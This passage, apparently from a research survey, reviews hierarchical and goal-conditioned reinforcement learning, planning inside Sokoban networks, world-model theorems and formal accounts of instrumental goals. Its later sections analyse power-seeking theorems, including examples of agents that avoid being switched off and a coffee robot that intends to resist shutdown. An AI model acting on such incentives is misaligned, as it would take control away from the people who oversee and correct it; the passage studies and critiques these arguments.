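Commitment also affects which route the manager learns. The right-hand corridor also has a jump, which can carry the robot all the way to the top. A robot committed to a subgoal halfway up would then have to walk back down to it, so with commitment this route always takes 14 steps, and the manager learns to go left. A manager that can choose again can use the jump, and if it doesn't happen the first time, the robot can step away and back to try again. Reaching the jump takes one step, failed attempts add two on average, and the walk along the top takes five, so the route takes eight steps on average.

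| Manager's policy | Must finish each subgoal | Can choose again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Best if it must finish each subgoal (left) | 12 | 11 |
| Best if it can choose again (right) | 14 | 8 |

Commitment therefore adds four steps in total. One comes from how the robot uses the policy it has learned, which Liu and Jing call execution suboptimality. The other three come from having learned the wrong policy, which they call policy suboptimality. They credit Sutton, Precup and Singh with identifying execution suboptimality in 1999.

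Liu and Jing proved that if a hierarchy has two levels and the manager's policy is the best one for its original schedule, then choosing the subgoal again at every step is at least as good as any other schedule, because the manager can always keep the current subgoal. The guarantee can fail in deeper hierarchies, where intermediate levels may pursue different rewards, or when the manager has not finished learning.

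### When to choose again

To test the cost in practice, Liu and Jing took agents trained with HAC and let the manager choose a new subgoal at every step, without any further training. Success rates are averages over ten runs:

| Task | Keeps each subgoal | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Ant reaching a target, with random jumps | 49% | 72% |
| Ant reaching a target | 92% | 94% |
| Ant in four rooms | 69% | 71% |
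| Robot arm | 73% | 76% |

In the first task, the ant had a 10% chance every ten steps of jumping to a random place on the map. In one recorded episode, a jump left the committed ant far from its subgoal, and it hardly moved for 13 steps. When the manager could choose again, it gave the ant a subgoal within reach. The gains on the other tasks are only two or three percentage points, as expected, since little happens in them to make a subgoal out of date.

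Option-Critic also learns when to end a decision. Its manager chooses among several skills, and each skill learns its probability of ending in each state. Liu and Jing tested it in a grid of four rooms where some moves sent the agent to a random square. In one setting with four skills, the agent took 138 steps on average when it followed the learned endings and 110 when it chose a skill again at every step. Training the manager to choose at every step reduced the average to 73. Both changes also helped in the other 11 settings, by varying amounts.

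Letting the manager choose a skill again at every step from the start of training worked much worse. The agent lost the long, consistent movements that help it explore, and no skill ran long enough to be trained properly on its own experience. The most successful version in these tests kept to each skill while collecting data, but learned values for a manager that could choose again, and let the manager do so after training. This fits the 2019 finding that decisions lasting many steps help mainly with exploration.

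Neither schedule is likely to be ideal for every manager. A manager with poor value estimates could replace a good subgoal with a worse one if it chooses again at every step. Liu and Jing suggest learning when to interrupt a subgoal while also learning the policies, but leave this to future work.

Managers that hold each subgoal for a fixed number of steps, as HIRO's does, need a further change before they can decide when to interrupt a subgoal. Their value estimates assume the subgoal is followed for the whole interval, so they don't give the value of the last three steps of a ten-step subgoal. Liu and Jing propose adding the time already spent on the subgoal as an input. Their other method, HTB, already learns values for each number of remaining steps, but uses them to train the manager, not to decide when to interrupt.

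## Intermediate skills that appear without subgoal inputs

Zhou and Kao's flat policy acts without subgoals, but it learns from them during training. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) trained without subgoals too. They gave simulated robot arms one difficult goal each, such as a block lying in the left-hand bin, with no rewards and no easier goals to practise on. The arms still learned to reach for, push and lift objects before they ever achieved the goal.

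### Learning values by matching actions to their futures

The method builds on contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns a value function without rewards. One network turns a state and an action into a vector φ(s, a), and another turns a possible future state into a vector ψ(s_f). Their dot product is a score for how likely the action is to lead to that future. Training repeats three steps:

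1. Pick a stored state and action, and a state that came later in the same episode. The gap between them is random, and averages about 100 steps if γ is 0.99.
2. Mix this true future with states that followed other stored actions.
3. Adjust both networks to give the true future a higher score than the others.

The third step maximises the logarithm of

e^(score of the true future) / sum of e^(score) over all the candidates

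If the true future scores 2 and two others score 0, the fraction is 7.39/9.39, or 0.79. Training pushes it towards 1. At the optimum, the score is

φ(s, a) · ψ(s_f) = log Q(s, a, s_f) − log ρ(s_f)

Here Q is the discounted probability of being in s_f after the action, and ρ is how often s_f appears as a future state overall. Since ρ doesn't depend on the action, the best action for a goal is the one with the highest score. An action that makes the goal three times as likely as another scores log 3, or about 1.1, higher. The policy, or actor, learns to choose high-scoring actions and gets a bonus for keeping some randomness.

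### One hard goal for every attempt

Researchers had usually collected data for this method by giving the policy a range of goals, from easy to hard. Liu and colleagues' one change was to give it the single hard goal in every attempt. They still used the collected data to train the actor on many goals. When they trained the actor on the hard goal alone, performance fell.

They had expected the change to work badly. Until the agent reaches the goal, its value estimates for that goal have no successes behind them, and the method has no explicit incentive to explore. They tested it on three robot-arm tasks and a spiral maze:

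| Task | Random policy | Attempts before the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | no success in 600,000 attempts | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | no success in 600,000 attempts | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg in a hole | no success in 600,000 attempts | 15,895 |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | no success in 400,000 attempts | 11,724 |

The last column gives averages over five runs. On all four tasks, the agent had a considerably higher success rate than a version that practised on a range of goals designed by people. It also beat a system in which a second policy proposed subgoals halfway to the goal. That system made progress only in the maze. A standard flat algorithm rarely succeeded, even with hindsight relabelling or a detailed hand-written reward.

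The advantage depended on the design of the value network. When Liu and colleagues replaced the dot product with a concatenated network, the agent no longer explored effectively.

Saved copies of the agent show that in all three arm tasks it first learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick the object up and direct it. The earlier skills are prerequisites for the later ones, since an arm can't lift a block that it can't reach. But a skill can turn out to be useful without the agent having learned it for that use, so being a prerequisite isn't enough to make reaching an instrumental subgoal.

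Some of the early behaviour did not help with the task. The arm punched the lid and flipped it over, pushed the block far away in a random direction, and knocked the peg against the box. Liu and colleagues compare this to play. The agent explored less once it was succeeding regularly. Agents in different runs settled on different methods. One pushed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it across, while another lifted it and dropped it gently. In the peg task, the agent learned to pick up the peg again after dropping it, which looks more like a means to the goal than the early behaviour does.

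### Why the agent explores

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu et al., 2025) suggests that the agent is drawn to states that its networks represent as similar to the goal. The paper assumes that training makes φ(s, a) equal to the average of ψ over the states that follow. The score φ(s, a) · ψ(g) is then the average similarity between those states and the goal, so an actor that maximises the score behaves as if it were rewarded for similarity to the goal.

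At first, all states have nearly the same vector, so they all seem similar to the goal. The part that the vectors share doesn't help distinguish one future from another, so training gradually removes it from the vectors of states that the agent has visited. Those states then seem less similar to the goal than unvisited ones do, so the agent moves toward unvisited states. After it finds the goal, the vectors of states along the successful route become more similar to the goal's, so the agent repeats the route.

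Bastankhah and colleagues tested this explanation in mazes and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A version that stored one vector per state in a table explored the same way, so the effect doesn't require neural networks. When they replaced the vectors with a table of separate similarity scores, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience.

They also edited the vectors directly. In a maze of four rooms, they gave a patch of floor the same vector as the goal. The agent often detoured to this patch, even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector, the agent avoided that room and found another route.

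The detours suggest that this agent seeks out intermediate states because they resemble the goal, whether or not they lead to it. That would also explain the play, since a flipped lid or a distant block is at first another unvisited state. But these experiments didn't include the robot arm, so the explanation may not fully account for how the arm learned to grasp and lift.

### Plans inside a Sokoban-playing network

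In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate steps inside an agent that has no goal input. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no built-in component for predicting the results of its actions. Its network has three layers with memory, runs through them three times before each move, and keeps 32 numbers per layer for every square of the board.

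The researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted two things:

- the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did
- the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, if it ever did

Each probe used only the network's numbers for that square, yet it predicted far better than a probe that used the visible board. The network therefore held information about future moves that a simple classifier couldn't extract from the board.

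The predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. The network seemed to extend several routes at once, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels it began with an obvious route, then switched to a longer one when the first was blocked. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving.

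To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution. The agent normally took the short one. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level the long way. The table compares the probes' vectors with random vectors of similar size:

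| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The decoded plans also changed to follow the longer route, so the interventions did more than disrupt the next move. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only after these representations had formed.

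This is better evidence of instrumental subgoals than the order of the robot arm's skills. The network represents a push to a particular square as part of a route to a target, and it can drop that push when the route fails. There is experimental evidence that the routes affect its behaviour, but the evidence that it evaluates them comes mainly from individual examples.

### How the network builds its plans

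Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a similar process in a separately trained Sokoban network. The two studies share an author. The researchers could read the plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them represented future paths. For example, a high number for a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

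The network builds a route as follows:

1. It marks the first few squares of possible routes near the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. The weights between channels extend each route square by square, either straight on or round a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. If a box has two possible routes, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

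The weights in the second step encode how each push changes a box's position, so the network has learned part of a model of the game.

Taufeeque and colleagues then erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, which lowered the share of puzzles solved by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 11%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks.

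Editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86% of tests, slightly more than the 83% for probes. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement worked in 53% of tests, compared with 21% for probes. These channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the tests didn't exclude moments when it was pushing one. Bush and colleagues designed levels that gave the agent a choice of walking routes, which may be why their edits to its movement worked so much better.

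Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. They point out that it scores routes differently from the training reward. The reward slightly penalizes every step, but the network doesn't give longer routes a weaker signal. It usually chooses the shorter route because that route connects to the target sooner.

"Planning" seems a reasonable label for what a network does when it builds, compares and discards routes, but this is a narrow kind of planning. The network has a place for every square of the board, which makes routes easy to represent. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

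### A partial replication by AI agents

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of language-model agents a trained Sokoban agent and the research question from the Sokoban study, but withheld the findings and disabled web access. Over three runs, the team recovered an average of 76% of the study's 11 main findings. It did best at decoding future moves and worse at showing how plans form or affect behaviour. It did not discover that the network plans from both ends.

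Chung co-wrote both papers, so this confirmation isn't fully independent. The language models also date from 2026, so their training data may have included the original study. But memory alone is unlikely to explain the result, because other research systems using the same models recovered at most 19% of the findings.

Interventions are important because a probe can decode a network's future choice even when the network isn't planning it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), probes on some language models predicted fairly well which animal the model would name in its next sentence. The researchers then replaced the activations at the probed position with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. The model's choice did not change as expected if those activations held a plan, so the researchers concluded that planning was unlikely there.

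### A theorem about models of the environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what a goal-conditioned policy must have learned in order to be good at a wide range of goals. They proved that the policy must encode a model of its environment, meaning the probabilities P(s′|s, a) that each action leads to each next state. The theorem assumes that:

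- the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed rules, and every state can be reached from every other
- the agent observes the whole state and doesn't choose actions at random
- its goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences
- for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance

Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate each probability P = P(s′|s, a) with an error of at most

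√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for n = 51 and 0.011 for n = 5,001. Even an agent that fails often must encode an accurate model if its success rate on long enough sequences is close to the best possible.

The proof uses goals that force a choice. Suppose the corridor has a slippery floor, and a step right from square 3 works with unknown probability p. We give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can start with a step left and then have at most k of ten attempts to step right from square 3 succeed, or it can start with a step right and then have more than k succeed. The robot can't control how many attempts succeed, so its best first step depends on which outcome is more likely.

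If p is 0.7, the chance of more than six successes is 65% and the chance of more than seven is 38%. The best robot therefore starts by going right when k is 6 and left when k is 7. We can tell that p is about 0.7 by finding where the robot's choice switches.

Richens and colleagues also proved that this doesn't work for an agent whose goals concern only the state immediately after its first action, because its best policy need not contain any information about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered accurate models from agents that did well on average but failed completely at some goals. The models' average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem.

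The theorem doesn't apply directly to most systems that take a goal input. HIQL and the single-goal robot arm, for example, take one target state, whereas the proof relies on sequences and either-or goals. It also doesn't cover the Sokoban agent, which has no goal input and can make moves it can't undo. Richens and colleagues also stress that the policy encodes a model but doesn't necessarily use it to plan. In Sokoban, by contrast, the interventions are evidence that the agent uses its plans.

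### Newer results on world models

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. An agent could achieve half the best possible success rate by tossing a coin to choose its first step, but its choices would reveal nothing.

The extension also covers agents that can't observe the whole state. The goals refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell. If they referred only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent might not need a model of the hidden environment.

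Cifuentes also found simpler goals that are enough for agents that don't act at random. The original proof uses goals such as "exactly three successes in ten attempts", which can happen in 120 orders. In the new proof, the agent chooses between two sequences, such as a run of successes and a run of failures. The error also shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent falls short of the required success rate on a set of goals, an incorrect model of the environment can fit its policy as well as the true one. Someone who inferred a model from the policy alone could therefore get the environment wrong.

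Agents that adapt to changes in their environment must learn even more. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes an earlier result by Richens and Everitt showing that such agents must learn an approximate causal model. An agent that only has to handle new goals does not always need to know which of two linked variables affects the other.

A similar relationship between competence and model accuracy seems to hold for simpler goals. Letcher and colleagues extracted models from value networks of different sizes for their two-jointed arm. Better-performing agents had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error. Policies trained inside the better agents' models also did better on new goals, with a correlation of 0.95.

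## What makes a subgoal instrumental: formal definitions and a small example

An agent can have an accurate model of its world without using it to choose means to an end. To decide whether a state is a means, we need a definition of an instrumental subgoal. A map with seven places is enough to compare the main definitions.

A robot starts at S and can move to H or K. From H it can move to A, B or C, and from K only to D. All the roads are one-way, so A, B, C and D are end states. The robot gets a reward of 1 for entering its goal, the discount factor is 0.9, and each end state is equally likely to be the goal. The best possible values V(s, g) are:

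| | g = A | g = B | g = C | g = D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| any end state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column shows which places are useful for one goal. For goal A, moving from S to H raises the value from 0.9 to 1, while moving to K lowers it to 0. H is therefore instrumental for A, B and C, and K is instrumental for D.

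The averages measure how useful a place is to a robot whose goal we don't know. K has a low average, but it helps a robot reach D as much as H helps a robot reach A. A subgoal is instrumental if it helps with the goal the agent has, and convergent only if it helps with most of the goals the agent might have had.

### Variables worth controlling

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines instrumental goals for one goal at a time. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the agent's decision and its utility (here, the discounted reward). On the map, the robot's first move determines M, the place it occupies after one step. M affects which end state the robot reaches, and the end state determines the reward. The framework allows only one decision, so we fix the second move in advance by having the robot go straight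 to its goal if it can.

There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

expected utility with X as it would be under d ≠ expected utility

The left-hand side changes only X and whatever follows from X, leaving the decision's other effects the same. For goal A, the best first move leads to H and earns 0.9. If M changed to K, the robot would earn 0. The two numbers differ, so the robot has an incentive to control M.

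Suppose a lamp also lights up whenever the robot enters H. The robot's decision controls the lamp, but switching the lamp off would leave the reward at 0.9. The lamp is a side effect, so the robot has no incentive to control it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. The chain makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it. If all four end states had a utility of 1, the chain through M would still exist, but the robot would have no reason to prefer H or K.

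An engineer can check for such chains without knowing any of the numbers. In one of the paper's examples, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward instead on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The opinions then no longer affect the reward, so the incentive disappears.

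The system can't influence the opinions the user held beforehand, although it might benefit if it could. An earlier definition counted such variables too, and *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticizes it for including events the agent cannot bring about.

The definition picks out the variable M for all four goals but doesn't specify whether the robot is trying to reach H or K. We also can't use it to compare the strength of two incentives. Finally, it describes optimal policies, and a trained agent's policy may not be optimal.

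### Outcomes the agent intends

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, identify particular outcomes instead of variables. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other course of action just as good. An agent that follows policy π intends outcome o if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with the outcomes in Y fixed as they would be under π

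Y is a set of outcomes that includes o and contains nothing unnecessary. (The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which each outcome is fixed, so that the agent doesn't count as intending a result it got by luck.)

Suppose the robot's goal is A and its policy is to go to H and then to A. Heading for K instead would normally earn 0. If the robot were guaranteed to arrive at H anyway, it could continue to A and earn 0.9, the same as its policy earns. The robot therefore intends to reach H. Guaranteeing that the lamp lights up would not make heading for K any better, so the robot doesn't intend to light the lamp.

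In the paper's version of the coffee robot, the robot intends to get the beans, operate the machine and resist being switched off, because it could skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed. It also intends to fetch the coffee, since the definition covers ends as well as means, as does Everitt and colleagues'. To call an outcome instrumental, we must therefore also check that the agent doesn't value it for its own sake.

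Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a chain from the agent's decision to its utility, the same condition that Everitt and colleagues found.

### Testing intentions from behaviour

An agent's beliefs and values are often hidden, so Ward and colleagues also propose testing its behaviour by fixing the outcome in advance and seeing whether the agent acts differently. This is close to Bostrom's point that an agent should drop an instrumental subgoal once it stops helping.

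The paper applies the test to the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin. That agent kept running even when the coin was directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course, so it passes the test.

They also told the language model GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and explained that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". The model first steered the user towards "monkey" and, once the user had said it, moved on to "banana", as we would expect if "monkey" was an instrumental subgoal.

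Another example gave a more doubtful result. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the added sentence named the explosive, so a more natural explanation is that it made the model recognize what it was translating or give more weight to avoiding harm. It is hard to fix one outcome for a language model without changing anything else.

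Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their definition under two conditions. The agent must act optimally no matter how the experimenter changes the environment, and it must depart from its alternative policy only when that is strictly better for it. The second condition matters even on our map. If the robot will arrive at H whichever way it sets off, it loses nothing by setting off towards H as usual. An optimal robot might do that, and the test would then fail to detect the robot's intention.

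### POWER: value averaged over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, POWER, depends on a probability distribution over reward functions R:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over R of [ V_R(s) − R(s) ]

V_R(s) is the best possible return from state s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

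Our average used a single reward for entering the goal. In Turner and colleagues' setting, the agent earns a state's reward at every step it spends there, and a robot in an end state never leaves. With A as the goal, H is then worth 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9. Multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 1, as in our table.

POWER is therefore also 0.9 at S, 0.75 at H and 0.25 at K. The two measures differ only at the end states, where POWER is 0.25 instead of 0, because a robot already at its goal keeps collecting the reward.

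These numbers depend on the distribution of goals. If each state's reward is instead a random number between 0 and 1, H still has a POWER of 0.75, the expected maximum of three such numbers. K's rises to 0.5, because D's reward now averages 0.5.

A universal value function approximator estimates V(s, g), so averaging its estimates over all goals gives a rough measure of POWER for a robot with goals like those in our example. Schaul and colleagues found regularities across goals, and Turner and colleagues note that these suggest some states are valuable for many goals. A manager such as HIQL's, however, compares values for its one goal, without averaging over others.

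Turner and colleagues also connect POWER to older research on finding subgoals automatically. They describe Q-Cut, a 2002 method by Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, as finding and heading for "convergently instrumental bottleneck states". A bottleneck is a place that many routes have to pass through, such as a doorway between two rooms. Whether it is convergent depends on how many goals lie beyond it. On our map, H is a bottleneck because closing it would cut the robot off from three of the four end states. K is also a bottleneck, but only for D, which the robot can't reach any other way.

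### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all the ways of shuffling its rewards among the states. Their theorems don't require every goal to be equally likely.

Suppose A, B, C and D give rewards of 2, 5, 3 and 9 per step, and the robot's only goal is to maximize its long-run average reward. It should go to K, because D gives the highest reward. These four rewards can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The 9 is assigned to D in 6 of them and to A, B or C in the other 18, so H is the better choice in three quarters of the assignments.

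The general theorem compares two choices that lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes. If one set contains a copy of the other, then for any reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the choice with the larger set as favour the other choice. On our map, {A, B, C} contains a copy of {D}, since swapping A and D turns {D} into {A}. A related theorem applies at any discount factor if the routes also match, as they do here.

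The same argument applies to being switched off. Let D stand for "switched off" and K for allowing someone to press the switch. Three quarters of the shuffled reward functions then favour avoiding K. If H led to 99 end states instead of three, the figure would be 99%. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score. This count assumes that being switched off is no more likely to earn a high reward than any other outcome.

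The one-way roads also matter. If we add a road from K back to S, the robot can get from K to A in three steps, for a value of 0.81, which raises K's average from 0.25 to about 0.86. K now has more POWER than H, but H is still the best first move for A, B and C because going through K adds two steps.

Turner and colleagues use their own example to prove the same point, that an action leading to more POWER need not be optimal for most reward functions. This is because seeking power can mean taking a longer route. They also prove that if two states can reach each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.1 here, so an agent loses little POWER from a move it can reverse in one step.

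Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that when the discount factor γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

Real agents rarely have optimal policies. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but the existence of that policy hardly gives you the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each reward function.

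A goal-conditioned policy fits this version well because it already assigns a way of acting to each goal. Suppose the robot always reaches A from H and D from K, reaches B from H half the time, and never reaches C. H's average falls from 0.75 to (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.375, while K's stays at 0.25. If the robot could reach only A from H, the two places would give it equal power. An engineer could estimate this power by giving the policy many goals from each state and recording how often it succeeds.

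Later theorems by Turner and Tadepalli (2022) and by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extended this work towards trained agents. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) points out that these theorems, like the original ones, are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. A tendency to keep options open is much weaker than a drive to take control from people.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about an agent's designers. Shuffling a reward function treats the designers' choice as no more likely than the alternatives, but designers try to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour. Turner and colleagues accept that designers do this but think it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't favour harmful power-seeking, and neither their view nor Thorstad's follows from the theorems.

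### Gallow: random desires and later choices

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we can predict about a rational agent whose desires are drawn at random. Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would be valuable to have from what it would be rational to pursue. For example, if K has a road back to S, an agent at K can still reach every goal, but for most goals the trip to K isn't worthwhile.

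Gallow finds no bias either way in a one-off choice between two actions, and in the robot example H has an advantage only because the robot can choose again later. Suppose the robot values each end state at a random number between 0 and 1, and we ignore discounting. If chance decides where the robot goes after H, then H offers the average value of A, B and C, while K offers the value of D. Either is equally likely to be higher, so the robot chooses H half the time. If the robot makes the second choice itself, H offers the best of the three, so it chooses H three quarters of the time.

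This result depends on how we draw the desires. If the robot wants exactly one of the four end states, it prefers H in three of the four cases, even when the second choice is random, because H gives it a chance of reaching A, B or C.

Gallow finds three general biases:

- Agents favour actions that leave less to chance. Suppose the options are one outcome for certain, a second outcome for certain, or a coin toss between two others. If the desires follow independent bell curves, each certain outcome is best about 35% of the time and the coin toss about 30%. Averaging two outcomes makes an extremely good result less likely.
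- Agents favour keeping their present desires.
- Agents favour actions that give them more choices later.

The second bias supports Bostrom's claim about goal-content integrity, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or acquiring resources. The bias towards having more choices later may favour some of these in particular situations, but Gallow argues that having more options isn't the same as having power in the ordinary sense. More options take longer to consider, for example, and having more than others can cause resentment.

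### Tarsney: when power can be ranked

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original thesis. In the paper's model, an agent faces a finite series of choices and maximises expected utility. Its utilities are random. No outcome is favoured in advance, any pattern of preferences is possible, and there is almost no chance that the agent is indifferent to everything.

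Tarsney measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. One situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the situation that gives more power. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that situation.

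Survival is a plausible example. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, but a surviving agent could also choose to do nothing. If doing nothing would have the same results as being destroyed, a surviving agent can bring about every outcome that destruction would, and usually others. This seems to conflict with Gallow's conclusion about survival, but the argument relies on survival keeping later choices open, which Gallow agrees is a source of bias. Tarsney's argument would not apply to a shutdown that produces an outcome the agent could not otherwise bring about.

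H and K don't fit this comparison either, because each leads to outcomes the other rules out. Tarsney also considers a looser ranking that ignores which outcomes are available. If we swap A and D, H offers everything K does and more, so H ranks higher. In general, this looser ranking guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation. On our map the agent is more likely to choose H because, ignoring ties, D is the best of the four outcomes only a quarter of the time.

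Many situations can't be ranked even in this way. Suppose the robot can take one of two actions:

1. Rule out one end state of its choice, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others.
2. Raise the chance of one end state of its choice to one half, leaving a one-sixth chance of each of the others.

Which action gives a robot more useful power depends on its goal. If any end state except one meets the goal, the robot should take the first action, which always succeeds, while the second succeeds five times out of six. If only one end state meets the goal, it should take the second action, which succeeds half the time, while the first succeeds a third of the time.

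Tarsney uses this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the more likely choice for every random agent of this kind. POWER ranks every state, but only after we choose a distribution of reward functions.

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximise expected utility would want this power unless the drawbacks were large or their prospects were already very good. But Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what future AI systems will do if they exist alongside many others of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

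## Whether the goals in these systems are the subgoals alignment arguments describe

On all of these definitions, an agent pursues an instrumental subgoal because it helps with a further goal. A goal input comes with no such reason attached, so we have to look at where the goal came from and what happens to it:

| Case | Who chooses the goal | What it can express | Who earns reward for reaching it | Can it go when it stops helping? |
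|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal value function approximator | a user, or a program built around it | a state, or part of one | the policy for that goal | only if the user changes the input |
| Hindsight relabelling | the training procedure, after the attempt | anything the test f_g can check | the policy, on a stored copy of the attempt | the question doesn't arise, as the agent never pursued it |
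| FuN | the manager | a direction in a learned space | the worker, which also gets task reward | yes, with a new direction at every step |
| HIRO | the manager | a change in the ant's position and joints | the worker | yes, but usually only every ten steps |
| Director | the manager | any state the autoencoder can reproduce, including an inventory or a score | the worker | yes, but only every eight steps |
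| HIQL | the manager | a code for a state like those in the recordings | the worker, through relabelled recordings | yes, when the manager chooses again |
| Sokoban network | the network, with no goal input | routes for the boxes and the player | nobody | yes, in the examples studied |
| Keys-and-chests agent | nobody, as the habit emerged in training | collecting keys | nobody, since only chests paid | no, the agent kept collecting |
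| Bostrom's instrumental subgoal | the agent | anything the agent can represent | nobody, since its value comes from the final goal | yes, if the agent is rational |

HIRO's manager replaces its subgoal every ten steps, whether or not anything has changed, whereas an agent of the kind Bostrom describes drops a subgoal because it has worked out that the subgoal no longer helps. The last column does not show this difference.

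### The case for calling a manager's subgoals instrumental

HIRO trains its manager only on the task reward received while the worker pursues each subgoal. Training therefore favors a subgoal only if pursuing it led to task reward. The case that the subgoals are instrumental is even stronger for HIQL, because its manager takes the final goal as an input and can choose a different subgoal for a different goal without retraining.

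*Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, draws a distinction that fits this arrangement well. We can usually judge an event's terminal value from the event itself, but its instrumental value depends on what it leads to. The worker's reward resembles a terminal value, since we can calculate it at once from the ant's position and the subgoal. To judge whether the manager chose that subgoal well, we have to see how much task reward follows.

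An engineer could adapt Ward and colleagues' test for intentions by placing the ant at its subgoal by hand and letting the manager choose again. If the manager chose that place as a means of reaching the final goal, its next subgoal should lie further along the route.

The experiment wouldn't work for subgoals that act as commands, such as a point inside a wall, because nobody can put the ant there. In that case, the walk towards the wall is useful and may well be instrumental, even though the stated target isn't.

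### The worker treats the means as an end

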